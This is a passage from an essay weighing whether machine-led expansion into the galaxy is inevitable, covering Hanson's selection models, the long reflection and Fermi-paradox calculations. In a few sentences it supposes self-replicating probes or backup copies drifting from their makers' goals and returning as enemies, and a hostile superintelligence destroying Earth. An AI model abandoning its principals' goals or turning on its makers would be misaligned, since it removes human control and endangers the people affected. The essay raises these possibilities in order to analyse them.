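Both of Hanson's models imply that a colony should put its resources into growth at home while that growth is rapid. Hanson suggests that colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had begun to slow. A lack of interest in interstellar travel during a technological boom would therefore not be evidence against his view.

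The 1998 paper predicts that few colonists remain far behind the frontier, and that any stragglers are trying to leave quickly. Large amounts of resources lie unused there because they would have supported only slow growth, so an untouched system like ours could sit in the middle of a region that colonists passed through long ago. Astronomers might notice an unexplained shortage of the resources that allow fast growth, or a distant wall of colonisation.

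By 2008 this picture was less definite. Hanson points out that colonists can divert a tiny share of their resources to settlers who stay put and still remain competitive at the front. If even a few do so, the settlers can fill the region the front leaves behind, and later arrivals can't dislodge them because defenders have a large advantage. Selection hardly affects what these settlers want, so their aims could be almost arbitrary. The model therefore makes definite predictions about the active edge of the colonised region but few about the rest. In a colonised sphere with a radius of 10,000 light-years and an edge 100 light-years thick, the edge is about 3% of the volume.

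Hanson doesn't claim that any of this is inevitable. He puts at least a 5% chance on his assumptions applying well to at least 5% of our descendants, and says this would be very good for a forecast a million years ahead. That is reasonable for a model with so many assumptions, but it is much weaker than the claim that competition will certainly fill the galaxy.

### Would selection remove what people value?

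Hanson's colonists lose their leisure but keep their minds. Bostrom considered worse losses in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one scenario, people who have copied their minds into computers find it efficient to hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until the economy is productive but nobody in it is conscious. Jezos and bayeslord expect the opposite, that unconscious intelligences would lose out. In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but give up humour, love, art and play, because rivals who spend nothing on these earn more and make more copies of themselves. Bostrom presented both scenarios as possibilities, to show that evolution has no built-in tendency to preserve what we value. He thought only a singleton could reliably prevent such outcomes.

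Assadi compares the process to whales losing their feet. A trait disappears when it uses resources and no longer helps. Consciousness is such a trait if a mind can do the same work without it, using fewer resources, but nobody knows whether that is possible.

Goals may be easier to keep than this suggests. Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people. The Eudaimonians can keep up by behaving exactly like the Locusts until the race is over and building their happy societies afterwards. Their probes only need to carry an extra instruction to make the switch. Shulman guesses that this might take up a billionth of a probe's data and slow it by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the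 Eudaimonians would be one hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences that meteorites and uneven spacing between stars would cause.

The race can't go on forever, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and leaves only those within a few billion light-years accessible. A tiny handicap would be decisive in an endless race, but it may not be in this one. Shulman also expects mutation to be much rarer among probes than among animals, since computers can compare redundant copies of a program and correct errors. In a comment under the post, Hanson agrees that patient colonists could do this but says it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answers that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That seems right for probes that keep the goals their makers gave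 them, though one lineage that lost the instruction could keep racing after the others had stopped.

Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, identifies a related weakness. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. With hops of ten light-years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 10,000 generations. Sandberg considers a civilisation that launches directly at every reachable galaxy and then sends a second wave of probes to the stars inside each one. That would take only two generations, so selection would have very little opportunity to change the colonists' goals. The disagreement is largely about engineering, because Hanson explicitly assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage.

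If Shulman and Sandberg are right, competition in space need not produce a future that almost no one would have chosen. That would make expansion somewhat more likely, because a civilisation that cares about happiness or art could expand without giving those up.

### Why the race would begin

Selection can't act among colonists until there are some. Hanson's 1998 model starts with a wave of colonisation already under way, and his 2008 chapter assumes that our descendants survive and can build working seeds within half a million years. Assadi takes it as probable that civilisation will eventually expand into space, barring extinction, and asks how competition would then affect it. These assumptions are reasonable for studying what a frontier would be like, but they can't prove that there will be one.

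Competition on Earth might delay expansion to other stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take more than forty years to reach the nearest star and longer to build anything there. A state that spent a tenth of its income on such probes would have that much less for its army and industry, while rivals that sent none would give up nothing. Factories in the asteroid belt, however, could send products back in time to affect a war or a market. Competition is therefore a plausible reason for industry to spread through the solar system, as in Moravec's story, but a much weaker reason for it to spread to other stars.

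The comparison with farming also fails here. Foragers had to change because farmers took their land. Hanson assumes that the losses from invading a developed oasis exceed the gains, and Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing claimed resources, since the owners could destroy the resources first. On those assumptions, a society that stays at home is safe from those that leave. It will own a shrinking share of the galaxy, but it won't have to expand to survive.

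Defenders can reply that expansion needs only one willing agent. Suppose 100,000 independent groups are able to launch a probe, and each has only one chance in 10,000 of ever doing so. The probability that at least one launches is about 99.995%, and its descendants could then multiply. This reply is strong if the groups are independent. If they all obey the same law, or stay home for the same good reason, the probability could be far lower. The reply also depends more on variety among the groups than on rivalry between them.

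Another reply is that rivals would want to get there first. In Sandberg's analysis, a group can escape its competitors permanently by settling beyond the distance they can ever reach. In the discussion on Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman suggests that distant settlements could also provide defence and information to those at home, and that colonists within our galaxy could ship material back on slow orbits lasting many millions of years. A commenter doubts that shipping physical resources back is plausible but finds defence against other colonists more convincing. Hanson leaves open the possibility of cheap weapons that could destroy a settlement from a distance, and a society that feared them would have good reason to live in more than one place.

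Even a group determined to win the race might not leave soon. A probe that waits for better technology can overtake one that left earlier. If the distance is *L*, the early probe travels at *v*₁ and the later one travels at a higher speed *v*₂ after a delay *d*, the later probe arrives first whenever

*L*/*v*₁ > *d* + *L*/*v*₂

Sandberg finds that on a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of one billionth of light speed makes up for a year's wait. Competitors with long-range ambitions might therefore all wait until technology stops improving. A weaker group might still launch early and in secret, because it would expect to lose a fair race later. Waiting would only delay expansion, but it would leave more time for something else to happen first.

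### A competition that somebody wins

The rivalry might also end before expansion begins. Assadi notes that industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. If a new technology produced a similar jump in a country that already had 15%, as China and the United States each roughly do, that country might end up with 95% and be able to conquer everyone else. A country could also gain that ability without any change in relative wealth if it alone had a reliable defence against nuclear missiles.

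This may not happen, because several countries might make the jump at about the same time, and a small power can resist a large one if it has the right weapons. Assadi gives the example of North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. Unrestrained competition could still end in world conquest, which would remove the pressure that was supposed to make expansion unavoidable.

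The same thing could happen in a race for other galaxies. Sandberg considers two groups with unequal resources, each able to see what the other is doing. The richer group sends probes of the same mass to the same targets as the poorer one and uses its surplus to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere. If the poorer group concentrates on a few targets, the richer one can do the same. The poorer group's main hope is secrecy, or that dust and radiation limit useful speed enough that both sides' probes are equally fast. Otherwise, it may do best not to race.

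A victor with no rivals left would be a singleton, and whether it expanded would depend on what it wanted.

Defenders of the competitive view answer that no such order would last. All history so far has involved many competing entities, and no state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi thinks three things could stop competition from determining the future: world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong advantage for defence. But he says that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth stops supporting life. If that is a billion years away, the fraction is 0.1 per cent, and competing successors would have the rest of that time to start launching probes.

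However, those successors would not start from today's conditions. Assadi also points out that AI systems need not age, and that their owners could duplicate them, correct errors in their goals and reset them if the goals drifted. A government with such systems might last far longer than any human government has. If it did collapse after a million years, its machines could continue to enforce its rules, including a rule against leaving.

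## The view that expansion is one possible future among several

People who hold this view accept that machines might fill the galaxy, and some think it quite likely, but they argue that no one has ruled out the alternatives. Civilisation could end first, lose its industry for good, or decide that other stars aren't worth the trouble. This view is easier to defend than either of the previous ones, because a single plausible alternative is enough to show that expansion isn't inevitable. But that alternative has to last for millions of years, and many of the proposed ones probably wouldn't.

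### Two ways of sorting the future

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. In *extinction*, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a *plateau*, technology stops improving at today's level or not far above it. *Posthumanity* is a condition radically different from ours in at least one respect, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years.

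Posthumanity doesn't require expansion. People who lived to 600 and never left the Earth would count as posthuman. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. The galaxy could therefore stay empty even if his technological completion conjecture is true.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) treats expansion into space as one of four types of trajectory for civilisation. On a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. On a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events do it serious harm. On a *technological transformation* trajectory, breakthroughs in fields such as biotechnology and AI put it on a fundamentally different course. On an *astronomical* trajectory, it expands beyond its home planet into the accessible parts of the cosmos. The categories overlap, since a breakthrough in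 AI could cause a catastrophe or make starships affordable. The paper defines "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to the current population, including one led by robots, so machine expansion would be an astronomical trajectory even if no humans were left.

### What would keep a civilisation on each path

Extinction needs nothing to maintain it because it is an *absorbing state*, a condition that a system never leaves. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees put its chance of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than even. Bostrom adds that pessimists may be more likely to write books on the subject. These estimates also concern human extinction, which prevents expansion only if it happens before machines that can maintain themselves exist or destroys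 those machines too. If such machines wiped us out, they could still go to the stars.

A catastrophe short of extinction would prevent expansion only if it ended industry permanently. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but never recover from. Baum and colleagues are less confident of recovery. They expect survivors to keep or regain agriculture, but tentatively put the chance of regaining lost industry at about even. Industry developed only once, in Britain, although China, Greece, India and Rome had all been intellectually advanced agricultural civilisations. The cheapest fossil fuels and ores are also gone. But survivors could use wind and water power, and could dig steel out of ruined cities.

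Over very long periods, Bostrom's view looks more plausible. Baum and colleagues suggest that people may be able to develop agriculture only in the warm periods between ice ages, which come roughly every 100,000 years, and that perhaps a third of these periods are suitable. Over 100 million years, that pattern would give about 330 suitable periods. If each offered even a 1% chance of an industrial revolution, the chance of never having one would be under 4%. The greater danger is that the survivors die out before an industrial revolution happens.

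Recurrent collapse is harder to sustain. Its cause must affect every advanced civilisation and survive every attempt to prevent it, yet never kill everyone. Suppose each cycle has a 1% chance of ending the pattern, either through extinction or because people build a stable civilisation. The chance that the pattern survives 500 cycles is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. It can last forever only if the chance of ending falls quickly enough from one cycle to the next. If that chance starts at 1% and halves every cycle, the pattern has a 98% chance of never ending, but it is hard to see why the chance would fall like that.

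A plateau might be more likely to last, because a very stable political system could make change less and less likely. But something would still have to stop technology from advancing. Bostrom rejects physical law as the explanation, since physics seems to permit a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would only cause a delay if engineers can divide the work into feasible steps. An obstacle would also have to block every route to posthumanity, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. The remaining explanation is that people choose to stop developing the technology.

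Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future. Even if nothing else ended it, the brightening Sun eventually would. But it wouldn't necessarily give way to expansion.

The best candidate for a lasting alternative to expansion is a technologically transformed civilisation that stays at home. Bostrom suggests that a civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence might then have much better prospects, because it would have superintelligent foresight. It could use that foresight to stay at home, if it wanted to. Expansion would need less of this planning once it was under way, because distant settlements are unlikely to fail together. Even so, Baum and colleagues sketch versions of expansion in which growth reaches a limit or ends in a crash.

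### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

Astronomers who look for alien technology have often assumed that a civilisation's energy use keeps growing. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated that if humanity's energy use grew by 1% a year, it would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the output of 100 billion such stars in 5,800. The second figure is impossible for any civilisation limited by the speed of light, because even probes that left today at that speed would by then have reached only the stars within 5,800 light-years, a small part of the galaxy.

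In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) tried to replace this kind of extrapolation with a more systematic method called general morphological analysis. They listed the basic ways a future could vary and then combined them. For example, the economy might or might not have scarcity, one person, a few, everyone or nobody might rule, and society might be hierarchical or distributed. These options alone give 16 combinations, and a second table covers technology. The researchers discarded inconsistent combinations and merged similar ones, which left ten scenarios. They then considered what people in each scenario would need, and from this worked out what technosphere (the physical infrastructure of a technological society) a distant observer might detect.

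Three of the ten scenarios have stopped growing, two have collapsed into a stable state, one alternates between growth and collapse, and four are still growing. Only one grows fast enough to lead to interstellar expansion. A follow-up, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), gives a growth rate of 1% a year for a high-growth scenario. Over a thousand years, that would multiply energy use about 21,000-fold. Starting from today's level, the total would be more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and much of this activity would therefore have to take place elsewhere.

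Haqq-Misra and colleagues explicitly decline to attach probabilities to their scenarios. Counting the scenarios doesn't give interstellar expansion a 10% chance, because their number depends on how finely the researchers divided the options and which ones they merged. The researchers also left out human extinction and sudden turning points.

A thousand years is also very short for this question, since a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover only 100 light-years in that time. The researchers say that up to nine of the scenarios could be steady states that last much longer. But their consistency test shows only that the parts of a scenario fit together, not that such a society would survive a million years of accidents and changes of mind.

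### The case for declining to expand

One reason to stay at home is that leaving might be dangerous. In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that colonising the universe could make human annihilation more likely. Colonists on different worlds would diverge, partly through natural selection but mostly by altering their bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too, until they could hardly understand each other's intentions. This would create a *security dilemma*, in which each side arms for defence, the other sees preparations for an attack, and both can end up at war even if neither wanted it.

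Torres thinks no government could keep the peace between distant societies because, as Hanson argued, messages and ships would take too long to arrive. Torres also thinks deterrence would fail, because a victim would have too many possible attackers to know whom to retaliate against. A peaceful but frightened society might therefore strike first.

Torres's article drew on work by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who made his own case in *Dark Skies* (2020). *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) lists six dangers that Deudney identifies: new opportunities for war, worse natural hazards, weaker restraints on dangerous technology, totalitarian rule, descendants who become alien to one another, and unknown "monsters" that new technology might create. Asteroid deflection, for example, is dangerous because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also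 push one towards it.

The argument about divergence is weaker for machines than for people. If Shulman is right about error correction, a single fleet of probes might keep the same goals for a very long time. But different makers could still send probes with different goals, and those probes would have the same reasons to mistrust each other.

### Ćirković's reply

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković accuses Torres of treating very different colonisation projects as one. He points out that messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system and years or decades to travel between nearby stars. He considers the interstellar delays comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. Only colonisation on the scale of the galaxy or beyond involves delays of millennia or more. He therefore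 sees no reason to think that a colony on Mars would be more likely than staying on Earth to lead to new species and deadly conflict.

He is probably right about Mars, but his comparison with empires looks too generous. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can cope if a one-way message takes about three months and moving an army takes about six. Gottlieb infers that governable space extends about six light-months from the centre, whereas the nearest star is more than four light-years away. Deudney's example of asteroids also shows that some dangers could arise well inside the solar system.

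But the absence of a government doesn't guarantee war. Like Hanson and Sandberg, Ćirković thinks interstellar attackers would have little to gain, and he adds that billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. He also rejects Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns would release.

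These are good arguments against wars of plunder, but they are weaker against wars started out of fear, because the attacker would only want to remove a threat. Ćirković also expects minds that no longer depend on biology to leave evolved aggression behind. That wouldn't solve the security dilemma, because mistrust alone is enough to cause it.

Ćirković's political objection is more serious. Even if nobody leaves, people on Earth may alter themselves or copy their minds into computers, and become far more diverse. If diversity inevitably leads to war, the same argument would justify suppressing it on Earth, by force if necessary. Ćirković finds this conclusion repugnant, and adds that hostile groups on one planet could reach each other far more easily than groups thousands of light-years apart. Torres could answer that the danger comes from distance as well as diversity, since a government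 on Earth can respond quickly. But any authority that kept everyone at home would have to control people's choices indefinitely, so the worry about repression remains.

Torres's argument also assumes that no other civilisations can colonise the universe. If others can, Ćirković says, staying at home would leave the galaxy's resources to them. And if Torres is right that colonisation leads to war, an Earth without colonies would be an easy target.

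### Gottlieb's assessment

Gottlieb compares how well conscious beings would fare with and without colonies. Colonies could protect humanity from extinction because one disaster would be less likely to reach everyone, although a hostile superintelligence that destroyed the Earth could probably reach the colonies too. He thinks some of the dangers Deudney describes would exist even without colonies. People can transform themselves without leaving the Earth, and if anyone develops superintelligence, they will probably do so before or while space colonies are developed.

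The answer also depends on how much weight you give suffering. Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from David Althaus, in which you can create a world where *x* people live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely. The smallest *x* you would accept measures how heavily you weigh suffering against happiness. If you require a million people in the utopia, your exchange rate is 10,000 to 1. If you expect the ratio of happiness to suffering in the future to be higher than your rate, it makes sense to focus on ensuring there is a future. Otherwise, it makes more sense to focus on reducing the suffering in it.

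Gottlieb thinks we should colonise space, but he isn't especially confident. In his framework, only things that can be conscious have welfare, so unconscious machines, even a galaxy full of them, would matter only through their effects on conscious beings.

This dispute is about whether people *should* expand, which doesn't settle whether they will. Even if Torres and Deudney are right, a group that disagrees with them might launch a probe.

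### The long reflection

Gottlieb allows that it may be better to wait "till we are a little wiser". The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have developed a similar idea, the *long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level, then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what kind of future is worth having before anyone took an irreversible step. Settling other star systems could be such a step, since the first settlers might determine whose values spread. People might eventually decide to send machines everywhere, or they might decide not to send any.

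The delay might matter very little. Baum and colleagues compare civilisations that begin the same growth at different times. The late starter eventually catches up if growth stops at a fixed size, but remains smaller if growth stops at a fixed date. Space colonisation would have elements of both, because the universe's expansion slowly carries galaxies out of reach. But ten thousand years is tiny compared with the billions of years this takes.

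The main doubt is whether a long reflection could be stable. Bostrom raises several problems for any decision to give up technological development, and they apply here too. It is unclear how enough people would come to support such a decision, or how they would enforce it in every country and underground movement. They would also need to stop later generations from reversing it. If they relied on mass surveillance or mind control, those tools might themselves transform the human condition.

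A long reflection is less demanding than giving up technology for good, because it can allow research to continue and is supposed to end. But continued research would probably make probes cheaper, so more groups could eventually break the agreement, and a single successful launch might be enough to ruin it.

Preventing this might require a very powerful authority, which could suppress conclusions it disliked or refuse to give up its power. MacAskill calls a version of this problem the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to avoid locking in values too early. A long reflection could therefore settle the future by accident before the reflection was complete.

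### What the position has to show

Consider a civilisation that is still at home. Each century, it has a small chance *a* of dying out along with its machines, and a small chance *b* of starting an expansion that nobody can call back. If these chances stay constant and nothing else can end its time at home, the probability that it eventually expands is

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

For example, if *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 0.9%, expansion has a 90% chance of happening first and extinction a 10% chance. A real risk of extinction therefore means that expansion isn't certain. But on these assumptions, the chance of staying at home forever is zero, however small *a* and *b* are. Making *b* ten times smaller would only give the civilisation longer at home and make extinction more likely to come first.

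To stay at home forever, a civilisation would need both chances, *a* and *b*, to fall towards zero quickly enough. Better technology might reduce *a* by protecting the civilisation from disasters, but it would also make probes easier to build and could increase *b*. Anyone who thinks a flourishing civilisation could remain at home needs to explain why *b* would keep falling anyway. Perhaps its institutions would become ever more secure, or its machines would preserve a preference for staying and copy it without error. A consistent description of a contented society in the year 3000 doesn't explain why *b* would keep falling.

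## The view that advanced civilisations stay home, and what the empty sky shows

A civilisation that never left home would leave no trace at other stars, so the sky may offer some evidence of how common such civilisations are. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old and the Sun less than five billion, so civilisations elsewhere could have had a very long head start. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The *Fermi paradox* is the conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life could have arisen and the lack of any sign of it.

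Michael Hart and Frank Tipler turned Fermi's question into an argument. Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) treated the absence of visitors as evidence that astronomers should take seriously. Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, and then further expeditions from the colonies there. If the frontier moved at a tenth of the speed of light, it would cross most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. In 1980 Tipler replaced the colonists with self-replicating probes, which he expected every technological species to build. No such probes had been found, so he argued that other intelligent species do not exist, according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines.

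If expansion is normal and other civilisations came before us, their machines should be here, but they don't seem to be. People who think expansion is inevitable therefore have to say that no one came before us, or explain the missing machines some other way. The view that civilisations stay home is compatible with many having come before us.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimated how many alien probes should be in our solar system. He put the number of societies that have ever lived in the galaxy, counting colonies separately, at between 100,000 and 10 billion. He assumed that at least a tenth of them send out self-replicating probes, that each society that does so launches between one and ten missions, and that each mission reaches at least a hundredth of the galaxy. The lowest figures give 100 probes in our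 solar system and the highest give 100 billion. Wiley calls this absurd, and thinks it shows how serious the paradox is. But the result depends heavily on the number of societies. If there had only ever been ten, his lowest figures for everything else would give a hundredth of a probe.

Any theory that civilisations stay home also faces the objection of *non-exclusivity*, which is that the theory must hold for every civilisation because one exception could fill the galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes the same point about theories on which civilisations destroy themselves. If only 99% did so, the paradox would remain. If 10,000 earlier civilisations each decided independently, each would need a 99.993% chance of staying home to give even odds that none expanded. With five earlier civilisations, 87% would be enough. The objection is therefore very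 strong if the galaxy has produced many civilisations, but quite weak if it has produced a handful. It is also weaker if the same obstacle, such as a law of physics, stops everyone.

### Refusing to build replicators

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983, arguing that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes because of the danger to itself. A copying error might produce probes that attacked their makers or ignored the limits on their reproduction, and these could multiply until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into copies of themselves.

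Tipler had already suggested that engineers could design probes so that a faulty copy would never start working. Wiley adds a comparison with the human body, whose cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime. Filling the galaxy would take around 100 billion replications, or one for every 100,000 of those divisions. About 40% of people get cancer, so if risk were proportional to the number of copies, a mission would have roughly a one in 250,000 chance of producing a runaway probe. This estimate is rough because nobody has built such a probe, and its faults might not resemble those of cells.

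Even if the danger were much greater, it would be a poor explanation for an empty galaxy. A careless civilisation might launch probes anyway, and its runaway probes would threaten careful civilisations too. A careful civilisation that feared this might send out its own machines first, as a defence. Careful civilisations could also send probes that can't replicate, or that can make only a fixed number of copies.

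Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that civilisations might launch probes, but mutant probes would evolve to prey on the others and slow their spread. Wiley replies that, unlike predators on Earth, which can catch their prey, the mutants would be chasing probes that leave each star as fast as they can. The mutants would also have to stop to replicate, so they would struggle to reach the frontier.

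Sagan and Newman gave another reason for staying home, which Nielsen discusses in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams. A society of people who don't age must strictly control its population. Interstellar travel would be more dangerous than staying put, so over time the society would lose those who cared less about a long life and end up with "a profound commitment to stasis".

This is plausible for the people who remain, but those who leave could found their own societies, and the survivors would pass on their willingness to travel. Nielsen points out that if only 1% of seven billion people wanted to explore, there would be 70 million explorers. The argument is even weaker for machines, because a machine that leaves a copy at home doesn't risk its life by travelling.

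### Limits to growth

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that civilisations can't keep growing exponentially because consumption would eventually outrun resources, forcing them to slow down or collapse. Slow-growing civilisations might not have reached us yet, and fast-growing ones might have collapsed before we could see them. They cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari, an intelligent people whose population has not grown exponentially, and Easter Island, where they attribute a large fall in population to the loss of resources (other researchers dispute this). *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) supports their case with work in ecological economics, including evidence that the world economy's rapid growth since the 1950s is unsustainable.

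Exponential growth must end, but a civilisation could fill the galaxy without it. Hart's frontier moves at a constant speed, so the volume inside it grows with the cube of time and its annual growth rate keeps falling. After 10,000 years, the rate would be only 0.03%. Even a civilisation that doubled its number of star systems once every 100 million years would have 100 billion of them within four billion years. Growth would have to be slower than that, or stop, to explain an empty galaxy.

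Wiley raises a similar problem for theories in which interstellar societies collapse. Traffic between stars is limited, and colonies that exchange very little can't easily bring each other down, so each would have to fail separately. Any that survived could start expanding again.

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett's *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022) describes a more specific mechanism. Studies of cities have found that doubling the population more than doubles some measures of economic activity and energy use. If growth keeps accelerating in this way, demand becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if demand doubles in 100 years, and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, it becomes infinite within 200 years. Innovation can postpone the crisis, but each new crisis comes sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation connected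 into a single global city would eventually face crises faster than it could innovate. It would stop expanding, either because it burned out or because it saw the danger and chose stability over growth, which they call "homeostatic awakening".

The burnout mechanism depends on people interacting more as their society grows. That makes sense on one planet, but colonies around different stars would wait years for a reply, so they would not form one city. A civilisation could also launch self-replicating probes before it burned out, and the probes could carry on without it. For awakening to explain the empty sky, every civilisation that avoided burnout would have to choose not to expand and never reverse the decision.

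In Geoffrey Landis's percolation model, expansion can die out because some colonies found others and some never do. If each colony that expands can reach five new systems, and each new colony has less than a one in five chance of expanding further, expansion eventually stops. Even if the chance is somewhat higher, large regions can remain uncolonised, and we might live in one. Wiley thinks the model's assumptions are unnatural. They are hardest to defend for machines that copy their goals accurately, because if the first colony wanted to expand, nearly all its descendants would too.

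### Turning inward

John Smart's transcension hypothesis, proposed in 2012, is that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing, instead of colonising the galaxy. A civilisation that cared mainly about thinking would have good reason to stay compact, because distance slows thought down. Light crosses a ten-centimetre processor in a third of a billionth of a second, but an exchange with the nearest star would take more than eight years.

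Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, replies that it could do both. It could spend nearly all its resources on computing at home and a tiny fraction on backups around other stars. He argues that backups are worthwhile if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a disaster that would destroy an undivided civilisation, *V* is the value it places on surviving, and *c* is the cost of the backups. He estimates that a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which would be trivial for such a civilisation.

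The formula leaves out the danger from the backups. A distant copy could change its goals and come back as an enemy, as Sutton feared. If the backups added a risk *q* of destroying the civilisation, the condition would be closer to (*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*, and a cautious civilisation might reasonably stay home. But for all civilisations to stay home for this reason, each would have to judge *q* to be at least about as large as *p*, and their circumstances and values would presumably differ.

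The same problem affects a proposal by the astronomer Sergey Popov. As Ivliev describes it, Popov thinks that civilisations will hand their most complex decisions to AI, which will reject galactic expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. It may well reject those motives, but some AIs could still expand to gain resources, knowledge or safety. Under the *aestivation hypothesis*, civilisations are waiting for the universe to cool, because computation will then use less energy. They would have an incentive to claim resources before becoming dormant, because others might otherwise take them.

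### Perhaps nobody came first

The non-exclusivity objection only matters if there were earlier civilisations. Astronomers often estimate how many there are now with the Drake equation:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

*N* is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The first three factors are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, and the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three are the fraction of those planets where life begins, the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that we could detect. *L* is how long a detectable civilisation lasts.

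Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox arises because people use a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of having none is about 4 in 10^44. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the probability of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because several factors may be low together.

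The greatest uncertainty in the real equation is how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues take a typical value of one origin of life per habitable planet, but let the true rate vary around it with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The first row of the table below gives their probabilities before they consider observations of the sky, and each other row adds one kind of evidence.

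| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a large survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The formula behind the last row has no term for civilisations that choose to stay home. Someone who already expects civilisations to spread can conclude from it that we are almost certainly alone in the galaxy, but it can't be used to show that they would have spread. Someone who thinks most civilisations stay home should rely more on the other rows.

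The results also depend on how uncertain we are about the origin of life. A range of fifty orders of magnitude is reasonable because no one has made life from non-living chemicals or found a second example of it. Even if every other factor takes the most optimistic value in the literature, there is a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. We can therefore infer from the silence mainly that life is probably rare, and very little about whether civilisations die young or whether interstellar travel is possible. Sandberg and colleagues say that this conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

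### What silence does to the claim that civilisations expand

A small calculation shows why the number of earlier civilisations matters. Suppose there were either none or 100, with equal probability, and that civilisations either all expand visibly or each have a 1% chance of doing so, again with equal probability. This gives four combinations, each with an initial probability of 25%.

| Earlier civilisations | Chance that each expands | Chance of seeing none | Starting 25% × chance of seeing none |
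|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 36.6% | 9.2% |

The last column adds up to 59.2%. The two rows in which civilisations always expand contribute 25 percentage points of that, so the probability that they always expand is 25/59.2, or about 42%. Seeing nobody has lowered it only slightly, from 50%. The probability that there were no earlier civilisations has changed more, rising from 50% to about 85%.

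If we were certain that there had been 100 civilisations, the probability that civilisations always expand would fall to zero. Finding life elsewhere could therefore count against the claim that they always do. A separate origin of life on Mars, for example, would suggest that life begins easily and that there have been more civilisations than we would otherwise think. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson argues that evidence of aliens would probably be bad news for humanity. He reasons that something must prevent nearly all dead matter from becoming an expanding civilisation, so the easier the steps up to our stage, the harder the remaining ones are likely to be.

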